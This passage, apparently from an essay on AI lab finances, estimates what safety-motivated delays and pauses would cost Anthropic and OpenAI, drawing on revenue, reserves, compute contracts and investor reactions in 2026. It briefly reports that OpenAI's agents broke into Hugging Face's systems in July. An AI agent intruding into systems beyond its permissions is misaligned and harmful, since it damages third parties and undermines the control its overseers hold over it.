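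Lost sales are likely to cost more. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would otherwise grow 2.3x a year, and all of that growth comes from new models. If every future model arrives six weeks late, revenue at any given time will be about 9% lower than it would have been. At October's run rate, that is $7.4 billion a year. If wider use of existing models accounts for half the growth, the loss is about $3.8 billion. Neither estimate includes customers who leave for a rival that did not delay.

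Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called a six-week postponement substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. American labs are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay equals about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

A long pause would cost far more. If Anthropic alone stopped developing models for a year and its sales fell to half of October's level by the end of that year, with its other costs unchanged, it would use up about $37 billion, or a seventh of its reserves. If the pause continued and sales stayed at that level, each further year would cost about $104 billion because its compute contracts grow. Its money would run out early in the fourth year of the pause. It could last longer by cancelling the SpaceX contract, which would save up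 to $37 billion a year.

Amodei also wants the law to make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. If one round of the loop takes 15 months, a 90-day wait would extend it to 18 months and slow progress by up to a sixth. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version itself.

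### How investors and customers responded to the pauses of 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence of how slowing down affects a lab's finances. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. It paused training of its latest models in late September, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

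Revenue did not visibly suffer in the summer. OpenAI's run rate grew 77% in the third quarter, which included the August pause. The company still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

OpenAI may have lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November. GPT-6.2 came too late to explain the flat sales in October, so the missing release is a plausible cause. But The Wall Street Journal's sources did not mention it, and the end of the initial rush for GPT-6 could also have flattened sales.

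Investors did not seem to penalize OpenAI for the pauses. The day after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI later lowered both the amount and the target valuation, after reports had corrected its run rate from $70 billion to $50 billion and AI shares had fallen. Its sales and the market probably mattered more to investors than its safety decisions, though nobody can separate the effects of the three.

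Anthropic had a similar experience earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's revenue still grew faster in those months than at any other time in 2026, because it was selling other models that programmers wanted. A rival could have benefited later. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when OpenAI was catching up.

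Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced its latest delay. That suggests investors did not consider six weeks a serious setback, but the evidence is weak because the shares were also joining a major set of indexes. Tech Trenches pointed out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that follow them had to buy the shares.

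The delay was also partly known already, because Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month for security reasons, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic still had new products to sell, having released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated its most capable models ten days before the listing. Investors would probably react differently to a pause that stopped new releases for a year.

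Anthropic has now slowed down to some extent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from holding models back. Tech Trenches describes a narrower step, in which Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it improves its detection of misuse. The fourth-quarter accounts should give the first indication of the cost, although they will not separate it from the effects of competition.

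### Can a listed lab afford to wait?

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned shareholders in its prospectus that precautions could let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators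 on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The November delay goes further than that because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals, but it does not commit the company to a longer delay. Anthropic sets the dates, decides when the model is safe enough and can end the delay whenever it likes. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company could check whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

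Anthropic's present finances fit well with the argument that capital gives a lab room to wait. Its reserves could pay for a year's pause several times over, and about 45% of them came from the listing and the private placement. Without that money, Anthropic would have had to keep up its sales or return to investors much sooner, while its compute bills were rising. Shareholders cannot force it to end a pause, because the founders control the votes.

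The argument that dependence on growth removes this freedom is stronger over several years. Anthropic signed contracts whose yearly cost rises from about $71 billion to an average of $117 billion, and it can pay them comfortably only if sales keep growing. Each new contract makes a future pause more expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it does not.

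How much financial room a lab needs depends on how long it would have to wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the November steps but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible. Anthropic's reserves could pay for the six weeks it announced and a year or two more, but not for many years of pausing alone under its present contracts.

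An industry-wide pause would cost Anthropic less than pausing alone, because its customers could not leave for a better model. If its sales stayed flat, its reserves would last until about the end of 2030. On the same assumption, OpenAI's would last about 18 months unless it renegotiated its contracts. OpenAI's suppliers and their lenders could therefore face losses well before Anthropic's, so a government that imposed a long pause on every lab would have to consider who pays for compute that the labs have ordered and cannot afford.
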